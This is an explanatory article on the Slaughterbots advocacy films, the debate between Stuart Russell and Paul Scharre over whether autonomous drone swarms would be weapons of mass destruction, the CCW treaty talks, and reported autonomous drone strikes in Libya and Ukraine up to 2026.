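# Slaughterbots: the 2017 film about swarms of autonomous killer drones, its sequel and its influence

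## What the two films show and what they ask for

*Slaughterbots* is a fictional short film of just under eight minutes, released in November 2017, in which palm-sized drones recognise people by their faces and kill them with a small explosive charge, without anyone steering them. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for it, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, paid for the production. A sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, followed in November 2021. Both are advocacy films whose makers wanted a treaty against such weapons and timed each release to a United Nations meeting in Geneva where diplomats were debating one.

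### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Despite the word "autonomous", it has no will of its own. In a 2022 essay about his years in arms control, Russell compared such a weapon to a chess program. People write the program and somebody presses "start", but no person chooses the moves. The game soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before, and the program calculates its moves from the board. Similarly, an autonomous weapon calculates whom or what to hit from camera images that its operator did not have at launch. The user therefore "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", according to the 2021 position on these weapons by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body that helps to develop the law of war.

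A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous, however deadly it may be, because a person at a distance flies it and decides whether to fire. Other weapons are harder to classify. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, sorts weapons by the role of the human. With a human "in the loop", the weapon does nothing until a person acts. With a human "on the loop", the machine makes some decisions and a person can always step in. With a human "out of the loop", the machine selects and engages targets on its own. The entry puts a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area in this last category because the gun picks the targets, even though its commander can switch it off. It also includes missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome. Russell agrees that missile defences are autonomous but leaves them out of his argument because they shoot at missiles and not at people. The sequel's request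 depends on that distinction between targets.

### The treaty talks and the two organisations

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists 128 member states in *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The member states began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject in December 2016.

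The group must work and adopt its report by consensus, so a single objector can block a text. By the end of its first meeting, on 13–17 November 2017, 22 states wanted a ban, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), the campaign's own record of the meeting. France and Germany instead proposed a political declaration and a code of conduct with no legal force, and won the support of the European Union, Belgium, Spain and Switzerland. The United States wanted neither a political nor a legal agreement at that stage. The member states could agree only on ten more days of talks in 2018.

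Mary Wareham, who wrote that record, coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), the coalition of non-governmental organisations that presses for a ban. Its members joined forces in October 2012, as Human Rights Watch (2017) told the Geneva meeting, and took their case to the public the following year. By November 2017 the coalition had more than 65 members, according to the campaign's *The Way Forward to a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2017), a flyer for one of its briefings.

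The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is younger and has a wider brief. It makes grants, lobbies governments and works on several large-scale risks, mainly artificial intelligence. It had already released an open letter in 2015, signed by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among others, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons.

### Why Russell wanted a film

Russell came to the subject in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support and raised the possibility that a robot would mistake children with toy guns for fighters. He has since come to think that this emphasis on accidents was a strategic mistake. He was worried about weapons that worked as intended. He reasoned that without a human operator, a lethal machine can be far smaller and cheaper than a tank or a soldier with a gun, and an attacker can send out any number of them at once.

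He made this argument to the CCW in 2015, appealing to governments' self-interest because he doubted that moral arguments would persuade the ones that mattered. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted with him, but the Americans and the British were not. That July, 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed the open letter, and newspapers around the world reported it. Even so, the argument was not understood as he meant it.

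Russell blamed much of the trouble on the Terminator films. Journalists kept illustrating the subject with the films' killer robots, so readers took it for science fiction and thought the danger was Skynet, the software in the films that becomes conscious and turns on humanity. Officials thought the same. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that a very senior official at the US Defense Department had assured him "with a straight face" that the department's experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell had a different risk in mind, and he concluded that if this official had no clue what the researchers were talking about, probably nobody else did either. He wanted the film to show that "you can launch as many as you want", which in his view turns such weapons into weapons of mass destruction.

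He wrote a one-page treatment, but little of it survived. The production company, Space Digital, developed the script with him over several rounds, and opening with a sales pitch was entirely the company's idea. The Institute's money arrived once the script was roughly settled. Every drone in the film is computer-generated, including the one that sits in the presenter's hand.

The title is partly political. The team kept calling the weapons "drones" for want of a better word, and Russell knew that this upset the American government, which did not want its remotely piloted aircraft drawn into treaty talks. The makers thought up 10 or 15 names that people might use for the weapons once they were common, and "Slaughterbots" was one of them.

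### The 2017 film

*Slaughterbots* begins as a product launch. The chief executive of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, strides around a stage like Steve Jobs and presents a tiny drone. It performs tricks, then flies at a mannequin and blasts its skull open. The audience claps and laughs, in a mood Vice compared to the unveiling of a new iPhone. The executive stresses that the parts are ordinary, with cameras like those used for social media apps and facial recognition like a phone's. Then he plays footage of the drones killing people and tells the crowd, "Now trust me, these are all bad guys."

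The salesman then announces that nuclear weapons are obsolete. He says a $25 million order buys enough drones to kill half a city, and that nothing can stop them.

The rest of the film shows the product in use. Drones attack members of the US Congress. Larger ones blow holes in walls so that the small ones can get inside, and armed police patrol deserted streets. Drones then attack university students in several countries. DW's *Should 'killer robots' be banned?* (2018) highlights a scene in which drones smaller than a saucer buzz through a lecture hall and home in on particular students. The drones use social media to find their victims, and they kill only those who shared a certain critical video.

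Nobody in the story knows who is behind the attacks, and viewers have tended to supply their own answers. The Drive's *Slaughterbots Short Film Warns of the Dangers of Weaponized Drones* took the central point to be that people who mean harm can hack such machines, and others have written of terrorists and criminals. The attackers' anonymity is important to the film's argument. The salesman speaks of "bad guys", but the product will hunt any group its owner can describe, and an owner who stays anonymous has little to fear in return.

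At the end, Russell appears as himself for about forty seconds. Common Dreams printed most of what he says. He calls the film "more than just speculation" because it shows the results of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist. He says AI could benefit humanity enormously, "even in defense", but letting machines choose to kill people would be devastating to security and freedom. He adds that thousands of his fellow researchers agree and that the time to act is running out.

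Critics of the film need to be clear about whether they are answering Russell or the fictional salesman, since the two are easy to confuse. The salesman is the one who claims that nuclear weapons are obsolete, that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city and that the drones are unstoppable. When Crowder asked about the last claim, Russell replied that of course the salesman would say that. But Russell added that he knew of no effective countermeasure himself, and that the Defense Department had been looking for one for more than a decade.

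He said that building the drones would take good engineering but no research breakthrough, and he guessed that a wartime crash programme could do it in less than two years. The drones would not even have to be very reliable. He objected to handing the decision to kill over to AI, but he accepted its use in planning, logistics, intelligence analysis and missile defence, and rejected the view, often ascribed to him, that armies should have no AI at all.

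Russell does not mention a treaty or legal text in his on-screen appeal, but he first showed the film as part of a call for a ban. He presented it on Monday 13 November 2017, the opening day of the experts' meeting, at a briefing that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held alongside the official sessions. The Institute's announcement was titled *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017). The campaign wanted a new CCW protocol by the end of 2019 that would ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Russell told Crowder that the odds of a ban within ten years were less than even, and that a treaty might be only partial, for example covering antipersonnel weapons but not submarines or air combat.

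### The sequel

Four years later the Institute asked for almost exactly that. It released *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()* on 30 November 2021, shortly before the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, one of the larger meetings that the member states hold about every five years. The press release for the film was titled *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021).

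The sequel splices together fictional news clips, as Axios' *A dark view of the future of autonomous weapons* (2021) described it, and has no single plot or salesman on a stage. A weapon in a parked car shoots voters at a polling station. Four-legged robots with assault rifles rob a bank. A drone hits aircraft on the ground, and quadcopters carrying explosives attack a nightclub. In a Forbes article that also appeared as AMU's *‘If Human, Kill’*, David Hambling matched each of these scenes to a recent event or a product already on show, though not all of the real counterparts were autonomous.

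In between, fictional developers and officers give assurances that the technology is purely military, offers regime change without body bags, and will not fall into the wrong hands. DroneDJ's *Future of Life Institute continues call to ban AI-powered drone swarms* reports two of the machines' crude instructions, to kill men and to kill women. The last scene is slightly hopeful. Two enemies are about to kill each other when an autonomous drone spots them both. They recognise a common threat and act to save themselves.

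The remedy comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which recommended on 12 May 2021 that states adopt new binding rules in three parts. The first would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons. The third would regulate all other autonomous weapons by limiting their kinds of target, the duration, area and scale of their operation, and their use where civilians are present, and by requiring human supervision.

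The Institute built its appeal on the second part, which was a shrewd choice for two reasons. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich, told Defense One (2021) that the recommendation was "potentially game-changing", because the Red Cross had greatly influenced the earlier prohibitions on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines. The second part also applies to the weapons in the films, which a rule against unpredictable weapons might well miss. Arthur Holland Michel, of the UN's disarmament research institute, complained to Hambling that both films show machines more precise than real ones, able to tell men from children and armed people from unarmed. Viewers might welcome drones like that, since they seem better at sparing civilians than current drone strikes. A prohibition on targeting people would cover such drones however precise they are. JURIST's *Autonomous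 weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Red Cross's president and the UN secretary-general again asked states to prohibit both unpredictable and antipersonnel autonomous weapons.

The two films make different cases for a treaty. The first presents a future danger, in which unknown attackers use a military product to target people for their office or their opinions. In the second, the weapons are already in use (the Institute said that armies had used them in battle), and nearly anyone may be the attacker, from soldiers to bank robbers. The victims are often whoever happens to be voting or dancing, or every man or every woman. Russell had asked for action in general in 2017, while the sequel came with a specific rule for states to adopt.

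However, a treaty binds states, and many of the killers in both films do not seem to be states. The Institute argues that a ban would still limit the supply of drones. Max Tegmark, its co-founder and an AI researcher at MIT, told Hambling that a ban would push legitimate drone makers to vet their large customers, as firms that sell export-controlled technology already do. Russell made a similar argument in 2017, saying that chemical weapons are not hard to make but the Chemical Weapons Convention keeps large quantities off the market. He also conceded that someone who wants only a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, and that autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands.

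That reasoning suits the first film better than the second. A swarm that can kill half the people in a city has to come from a factory, which can be inspected and subjected to export rules. A single gun in a parked car outside a polling station does not need bulk supply. For attacks of that size, the case for the treaty has to rest on what Tegmark called stigma, the hope that a weapon rejected by respectable armies and companies will also be harder for everyone else to get.

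## The dispute over whether such drones would be weapons of mass destruction

Russell claims that small autonomous weapons would be weapons of mass destruction because of their numbers rather than what any one of them can do. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon group that drafted the American policy on autonomy in weapons, disputes this. In 2017 he worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. Between December 2017 and February 2018 the two sides argued in three articles in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. They largely agreed about what engineers could build but disagreed about what people would do with it.

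### The argument from scale

Rifles and remotely piloted drones need people to operate them. To do twice as much harm with guns, an army therefore needs twice as many soldiers as well as twice as many guns, as the Future of Life Institute points out in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*. Autonomous weapons need no operators at the moment of attack, so one person can launch as many as the arsenal holds.

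Russell calls this "scalable", a term he takes from computing. Google serves a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each customer and the company can always buy more hardware. He told Crowder that killing would work the same way once machines made the decision: "you can have as much death as you want".

In Stuart Russell's view, autonomous weapons must also be cheap to count as weapons of mass destruction. He worries much more about small drones than about autonomous tanks. With a new tank at around $9 million, he told Breaking Defense for *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city. In his 2022 essay, *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he imagined a million lethal quadcopters in one shipping container and admitted that he was speculating. In his view, anything that lets one person at a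 keyboard kill a million others is self-evidently a weapon of mass destruction.

He thinks such a weapon could be worse than a nuclear one in two respects. It can select its victims by group, for instance every male between 12 and 60 in a city, or every member of a religion, and it leaves the buildings standing. It also lets a war grow gradually from ten deaths to a thousand to a hundred thousand, without any step that clearly marks the start of a catastrophe, as a nuclear attack would.

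Russell concedes that a few dozen drones may as well have human pilots, so the argument applies only to larger numbers of drones. He may have conceded slightly too much, since a drone without an operator has no radio link for the defender to jam, as the computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver noted in *‘Slaughterbots’ and Other (Anticipated) Autonomous Weapons Problems* (2017). That would make even an attack with ten drones harder to stop, but it would not make those drones weapons of mass destruction.

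### Would governments build them in such numbers?

Scharre's first article, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), praises the film as propaganda but says that it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. Scharre accepts that the technology exists but rejects four of the film's assumptions: that governments will mass-produce lethal microdrones to use as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. In his view, these range from questionable to "completely fanciful". The engineer Robert J. Marks, who takes Scharre's side, reprints the list in his Mind Matters essay *Slaughterbots*.

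Russell replied in January 2018 with three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute: Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. Their article, *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots' — A Response*, concluded that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction. This is a more modest claim than the film's portrayal, in which the attacks have already happened. They added that Scharre's doubts about a ban did not fit the historical record, and that it was wishful thinking to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

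Russell's argument requires only that armies buy small antipersonnel drones in bulk for ordinary wars. The drones would then spread to others, who would use them to slaughter civilians. Scharre's version of the production assumption, that governments would order millions of microdrones for that purpose, is easy to reject because few would do so. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Russell recalled hearing in the White House that the United States would never develop or use weapons in such a way. He thought this naive even if the officials meant it. Armies did not buy Kalashnikov rifles for criminals and warlords, yet by his figure 75 million of them are now in private hands.

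Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on unconventional weapons who was the other guest on that podcast, thought the spread would depend on the type of drone. A swarm that includes robot tanks and artillery is hard to pass on, while quadcopters and the software that coordinates them are much easier. Russell replied that he was talking about the small ones. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Kallenborn argued that some states would refuse to build fully autonomous swarms for practical or ethical reasons, but that others surely would not. He cited the firebombing of Dresden and Syria's use of chemical weapons as evidence of how little civilian deaths have troubled some governments. This is a reasonable guess about motives, but it is little help in estimating quantities, which Russell's argument depends on.

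### Would defences stop them?

Scharre was most scornful about the claim that nothing can stop the drones. He wrote that every military technology has a countermeasure and that the US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam, hack or ensnare small drones. He argued that even chicken wire would defeat the ones in the film, and that defenders could use more than one layer of protection if bigger drones blasted holes in the walls. He later told Breaking Defense that as a threat grows, so does the incentive to pay for countermeasures. The Breaking Defense article also suggested that a mass attack might work only once, as the hijackings of 11 September 2001 did.

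Russell had discussed several of these defences with Crowder a few weeks before Scharre's article appeared. He knew of a naval laser that brought down one fairly large drone at a time, and doubted that it would help against a very large swarm. He thought that engineers could harden drones against electromagnetic pulses. Friendly swarms could fight hostile ones, but the defender would have to station them almost everywhere an attack might happen. He was not confident in the idea of everyone carrying a personal anti-swarm device.

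Some invented numbers illustrate the two men's disagreement. Suppose an attacker launches 10,000 microdrones at a city at once. This would take 10,000 pilots if the drones were flown remotely, but almost none if they were autonomous. If the city stops 90 percent of them, 1,000 get through, and if it stops 99 percent, 100 do. Even if every drone that gets through kills someone, the result is a massacre, but nowhere near the half a city that the film's salesman promises.

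The attacker can respond by sending more drones. To get *k* drones past a defence that stops a share *p* of them, the attacker has to send *k*/(1 − *p*). Getting a thousand past the 99 percent defence takes 100,000 drones, ten times as many as before. If each drone needed a human pilot, the attacker would have to find another 90,000 people, which nobody could do secretly. Without pilots, the attacker needs more money, factory time and transport. Autonomy therefore removes one limit on scale, but production, delivery and defence still limit it. It also lets an attacker who can produce drones cheaply enough compensate for a good defence by building more.

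The arithmetic assumes that defences stop a fixed share of the drones, but real defences would not. Ammunition and interceptors run out, so a larger swarm would get a larger share through. Chicken wire stops the ten-thousandth drone as well as the first, but it protects people only where someone has put it up, and they still have to go outdoors.

Range is also a limit, though it gets less attention in the dispute. A sceptical commenter on the forum essay *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* points out that small drones do not fly far, so one or a few containers threaten only the area nearby. A container of a million drones could not reach a million people unless they lived around it.

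Weaver shared Russell's fear but thought that autonomous weapons were inevitable and that even North Korea could mass-produce them. The American military was already funding research on protecting convoys from swarms, but he doubted that the results would suit a city. He argued that police could not fire lasers or bullets over a crowded street or keep a secret device in every car, and that a town would not pay a million dollars for one system. He wanted the government to fund many small research projects on cheap civilian defences, safe enough that a stray shot would "annoy or injure instead of maim or kill".

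Weaver proposed no treaty, but one would complement the defences he recommended by reducing the number of drones an attacker could send. If a treaty limited the attacker in the example to 1,000 drones, a defence that stopped 99 percent of them would let through ten. His article is also a useful corrective to Scharre, because a countermeasure that protects a base or a convoy may do very little for people at a bus stop.

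### Could terrorists get a swarm?

Scharre's two remaining assumptions concern terrorists. He thinks that governments can keep military-grade weapons away from them. But in a passage that Mind Matters quotes, he writes that nothing can keep the basic technology out of their hands, because hobby drones are everywhere, just as nothing keeps them from driving cars into crowds. The two claims are compatible if the improvised weapons stay crude and few.

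Russell also expects small attacks whatever governments do. Breaking Defense reports that no spy agency or inspectorate could catch everyone who makes a handful of armed drones, and that Russell sees mass production as the real barrier. The two men differ over whether a terrorist group could ever obtain thousands of drones that work together.

Kallenborn's favourite example supports Scharre's side. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had perhaps a billion dollars and worked with former Russian soldiers, but its biological weapons programme was still a fiasco. One member fell into a vat of what the cult thought was a deadly toxin and climbed out unharmed. Russell replied on the Future of Life Institute podcast that terrorists have struggled with such weapons partly because no company makes and sells them, whereas companies already sell autonomous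 weapons. That is a fair reply about groups that can buy the weapons, but a group that had to build its own swarm would face something like Aum's problem.

Armed groups had just sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria when Scharre wrote his closing piece, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018). He expected more such attacks, at larger scales, with more autonomy and eventually with real swarming. But he did not think non-state groups were likely to reach a scale that could reasonably be called mass destruction.

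Even if Scharre is right, his argument addresses only part of the film, because he assumes the attackers are terrorists and the story never identifies them. Russell also worries about governments that stockpile swarms in secret and smuggle them into an enemy's capital. A government does not have to steal military weapons, and it can coordinate a large attack. Two of Scharre's four objections therefore do not apply to states, which leaves those about production and defence.

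### Would a ban help?

Scharre also argued that a treaty would not stop terrorists from improvising crude robotic weapons and might not even cover the drones in the film, which he called "fairly discriminate".

The main answer to the complaint about improvised weapons is Russell's comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which in his view prevents mass production even though chemical weapons are easy to make. He told Crowder that when Syria made and used small amounts, other countries responded harshly. He gave industry much of the credit, because a chemical company that receives an order for 500 tons of a weapon ingredient has to find out who the customer is before it ships anything. He wanted drone makers to check their customers in the same way and to report large orders. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system and does not require industry to cooperate, which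 he considered a big weakness. The World Economic Forum (2022) added a parallel with American rules on how much uranium a private person may own.

Russell also argues in his 2022 essay that the American and British governments, in opposing biological weapons, already accepted the reasoning he applies to small drones. In 1966 a group of American scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap means of mass extermination. Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that they would make the United States less secure and renounced them in 1969. Britain then helped to start negotiations for the biological weapons treaty.

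These precedents are good but not perfect. Marks objects that Syria's ruler went on killing with chemical weapons and that treaties are useful only "among the honorable". But Russell's standard is whether anyone produces the weapon in bulk, not whether anyone uses it. Kallenborn said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they could not control them and feared that the wind would blow them back. This does more to weaken the comparison. Armies have a better reason to keep a drone that goes where its owner sends it.

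Landmines may therefore be a closer comparison. In *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), another of the Institute's podcasts, Scharre explained that the law permitted mines as long as armies marked and recorded the minefields. Many countries instead scattered them from the air, and a global movement responded by seeking to ban mines entirely. Some people want to keep autonomous weapons from armies for the same reason. Scharre called their argument "pretty reasonable and defensible" but did not adopt it.

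Inspection is harder for drones than for chemicals. Full autonomy exists mainly in computer code, as Kallenborn wrote for the Modern War Institute, so an inspector cannot see it by looking at a drone. Russell's argument suggests that inspectors could partly get around this by comparing the number of drones with the number of pilots. An army with 50,000 armed microdrones but only 200 pilots would clearly have autonomous weapons.

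Scharre was right that the film's "fairly discriminate" drones raise a problem for drafting a treaty. In the law of war, to discriminate is to tell fighters from civilians, so a treaty against indiscriminate weapons might not cover these drones, though the ban proposed in the sequel would. But in the film, the drones' precision is used to murder politicians and students, which is already illegal. Scharre reported in 2020 that some governments raise this objection and say that forbidding the same act twice adds nothing. This is a good objection to another law about the use of weapons, but it doesn't apply to Russell's proposal to stop their production.

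Scharre does not dismiss every fear about selective killing. He told the Institute that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, which is one of the last checks on a dictator, and that autonomous weapons could remove this check. In his closing piece, he thanked Russell and the others for their thorough reply and said he wanted to explain the disagreements, not argue. He wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about how it will turn out, and that their differences have "as much to do with sociology, politics, and how human institutions react" as with science and engineering.

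### Which swarms would count

Part of the dispute is about the label, which has consequences. Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force, cites a count of 20 definitions within the American government alone. Some only list nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which excludes drones without giving a reason. Others go by the damage done and would include the airliners used in the 11 September attacks. Kallenborn therefore asked why people set these weapons apart, and found three reasons: how much harm they do, the moral objection that they cannot spare civilians, and their unusual ways of killing, such as disease or radiation, which require special protection.

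He concluded that only armed swarms that move and choose their targets without human control qualify. They can do enough harm, because the owner can add drones until the swarm passes any threshold. They also raise the moral objection, because the machines of 2020 could not reliably tell a rifle from a rake, or a wounded soldier from one still fighting. Their way of killing is ordinary, since each drone carries a conventional explosive or gun, but he considered two of the three grounds sufficient.

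His test of harm is too broad on its own, because ten thousand crewed bombers would also pass any threshold. As Russell argues, the swarm differs because it needs so few people.

Kallenborn and Russell both call such swarms weapons of mass destruction, but their moral reasons are nearly opposite. Kallenborn condemns the swarm because it cannot tell people apart, while Russell's worst case is a swarm that tells them apart well enough to kill only one ethnic group. As machine recognition improves, Kallenborn's objection weakens, as he acknowledged, and Russell's becomes stronger.

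If governments accepted the label, treaties that keep weapons of mass destruction off the seabed and out of orbit would apply to such swarms, and the case for export controls would be stronger. The label could also affect decisions about going to war. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 percent of Americans wanted their military involved in Syria, but 63 percent did if Syria used chemical weapons on its people. Kallenborn did not think swarms would replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent, because too many defences might work against them. He later said that a million drones might do as much harm as the bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, though not as much as the largest hydrogen bombs. Russell accepted this but replied on the Future of Life Institute podcast that a swarm could still control a city the size of New York by killing a few chosen people and staying there.

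### Who has to prove what

The only purely logical step in Russell's argument is that a shortage of pilots cannot limit the number of drones if no drone needs a pilot. Scharre did not need to dispute this. Whether it leads to mass killing is a question of fact, because somebody would also have to make the drones, get them within range and send enough of them past the defences.

Russell and his colleagues have to show that states would buy small antipersonnel drones in the hundreds of thousands, and that an attacker could get them within reach of that many people. If they want to include terrorists among the attackers, they also have to show that drones would leak from state stockpiles, as rifles did. Scharre says that countermeasures exist, so he has to show that a city could afford to protect everyone in it, not just that wire mesh stops a drone. The treaty's supporters have to show that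 inspectors could recognise a forbidden stockpile and that armies would give up a weapon they find useful.

A forecast that swarms will kill half a city needs a great deal of proof, but a preventive treaty needs less, because the clearest proof of mass production would be the stockpiles that the treaty should prevent. The January 2018 reply claimed only that the danger was plausible. Scharre gave good reasons to doubt that terrorists could pose this danger, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a state with a factory could.

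## What has been built and used since 2017

Scharre and Russell agreed that engineers could build the drones in the film, but not everyone around them did. Russell recalled in his 2022 essay that when he spoke in Geneva in 2015, Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners thought autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away. His colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops". Britain's Ministry of Defence considered some degree of autonomy "probably achievable now" for certain scenarios.

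### The forecasts

After Russell's presentation in November 2017, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. A Turkish manufacturer with government ties had already unveiled the Kargu, an armed drone that later appeared in Libya, earlier that year.

Russell told Crowder that in a few months a team could build a single quadcopter that would fly into a building, find a particular person by their face "and give them a rose or something like that". He guessed that a wartime crash programme could mass-produce a miniature, armed version in less than two years. The Economist was more cautious. After looking at American military research on very small robots in December 2017, it wrote that the idea of slaughterbots might seem "a lot less fictional" by 2022, when one of the programmes was due to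 end.

Russell's estimate is hard to check because it depends on a crash programme that no government has announced. The war in Ukraine is the closest equivalent, but the drones it has produced are mostly larger and serve other purposes. The Economist's prediction was easier to get right because it concerned only how the idea would seem. In March 2022, Fortune (2022) described small semi-autonomous drones that cost a fraction as much as a Predator, the large American drone, and that infantry soldiers could use after a little training. The hardware was ordinary by then, but these drones still involved a human operator, and full autonomy was still mostly missing.

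### Small enough and deadly enough

The film's drone fits in a hand and can kill. The smallest quadcopters were already only 3 centimetres across in 2015, but making them fly well indoors was harder than making them small. One of the American prototypes that The Economist discussed weighed less than 30 grams and was easily destabilised by its own turbulence when it flew too close to a wall.

In April 2018 the Swiss government's Drones and Robotics Centre, citing the film, tested a very small explosive charge on a model of a human head. It concluded that the injuries would be so severe "that the chances of survival are very small". The test showed that so little explosive can kill, but not that a drone could find a moving person and get close enough. Russell claimed more than this in 2019, when he told Breaking Defense that the Swiss "made some to see if they would work — and they do".

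The drones armies have used are bigger. The Kargu-2 is the size of a dinner plate and carries enough explosive to destroy a vehicle. Range is probably one reason, because an army that has to reach targets behind a front line will choose the larger aircraft. The sceptical forum commenter who raised the problem of range estimated in 2020 that the cheapest micro drones flew about 100 metres, while consumer models with a range of kilometres cost from several hundred to several thousand dollars.

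### What happened in Libya

When the sequel came out in 2021, the Future of Life Institute said that armies had already used slaughterbots in battle. The best-known case at the time was from Libya, where the internationally recognised government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020.

The UN experts who monitored the Libyan arms embargo (2021) wrote that "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had attacked convoys and retreating troops. They gave the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous system. They wrote that these weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

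The word "or" leaves open whether remotely piloted aircraft, Kargu-2s or both hit any given convoy. In this passage, the experts did not describe a particular attack by a Kargu-2 or attribute any death to one. The passage also doesn't establish that the drones chose their own targets, because a weapon that can work without a data link may still have one, with a person using it. The evidence for the whole account of the fighting included confidential military sources, UN field reporting, two think-tank papers, the experts' own analysis and social media commentary. The experts were more definite about the supply of the weapon, listing the Kargu-2 among Turkey's breaches of the embargo, with an identification date of 27 May 2020.

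Later accounts dropped the uncertainty. Russell wrote that Haftar's men were "autonomously" hunted down, a word not in the UN sentence. Swissinfo's *Swiss army uses drone technology. Should we worry?* dated the event to 2021 and stated as fact that the Libyan army had used autonomous quadcopters to search for and attack people. Both versions may be true, but the UN experts did not establish either.

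The claim of earlier use also depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that the usual definition covers some missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. By that definition, autonomous weapons had been killing people for decades before either film. If "slaughterbot" means the palm-sized, face-recognising drone of the first film, there was no known use in 2021. The Institute needed a case between these two, in which a machine flew off, searched for people and attacked those it found. Libya may have been such a case, but the UN report is not good enough evidence to say so.

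### Ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode"

A clearer claim came from Ukraine in June 2026, about a test two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur who now has a drone company, told New Scientist that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Chasiv Yar. According to Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the drones then switched to an onboard AI mode and searched for targets inside a defined area. There was no video feed. Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The test reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, and Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes it as a one-off.

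If the account is right, this is much closer to Russell's fear than anything the UN experts described, because nobody chose the victims. But the account comes mainly from a man in the drone business, and the drones had no video feed to show what they had hit. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still qualified the claim with "if confirmed".

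The drones in the test also selected targets more crudely than the film's drones, which pass over most people to reach the ones on their list. The test drones reportedly attacked whatever they found, and the only selection was the choice of area. A commander could tolerate that only where everyone in the area is an enemy soldier, which is hard to be sure of.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. They were a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that Ukrainian officials and drone experts believed AI had guided the drone without a human operator. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts think these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop.

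The evidence is physical, which makes it better than the evidence from Libya. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the newspaper's investigation. The drones, small winged aircraft called Molniyas, carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The wreckage contained small Nvidia computers. One was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its stored images of the terrain and code indicating what kinds of target it would recognise.

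The evidence has gaps, however. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the one that killed the three people. The investigators work for a country at war with Russia, and *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) notes that the Russian authorities have not publicly acknowledged the incident. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but weaker evidence of how much the machine decided.

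On the investigators' account, the drone decided little. People sent it to a specific petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), and on arrival it was supposed to pick a final target, such as a propane tank. Until then, according to Meduza, both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator had already chosen. Letting the drone choose which object to hit is a real new step, but it chooses within a place that a person picked.

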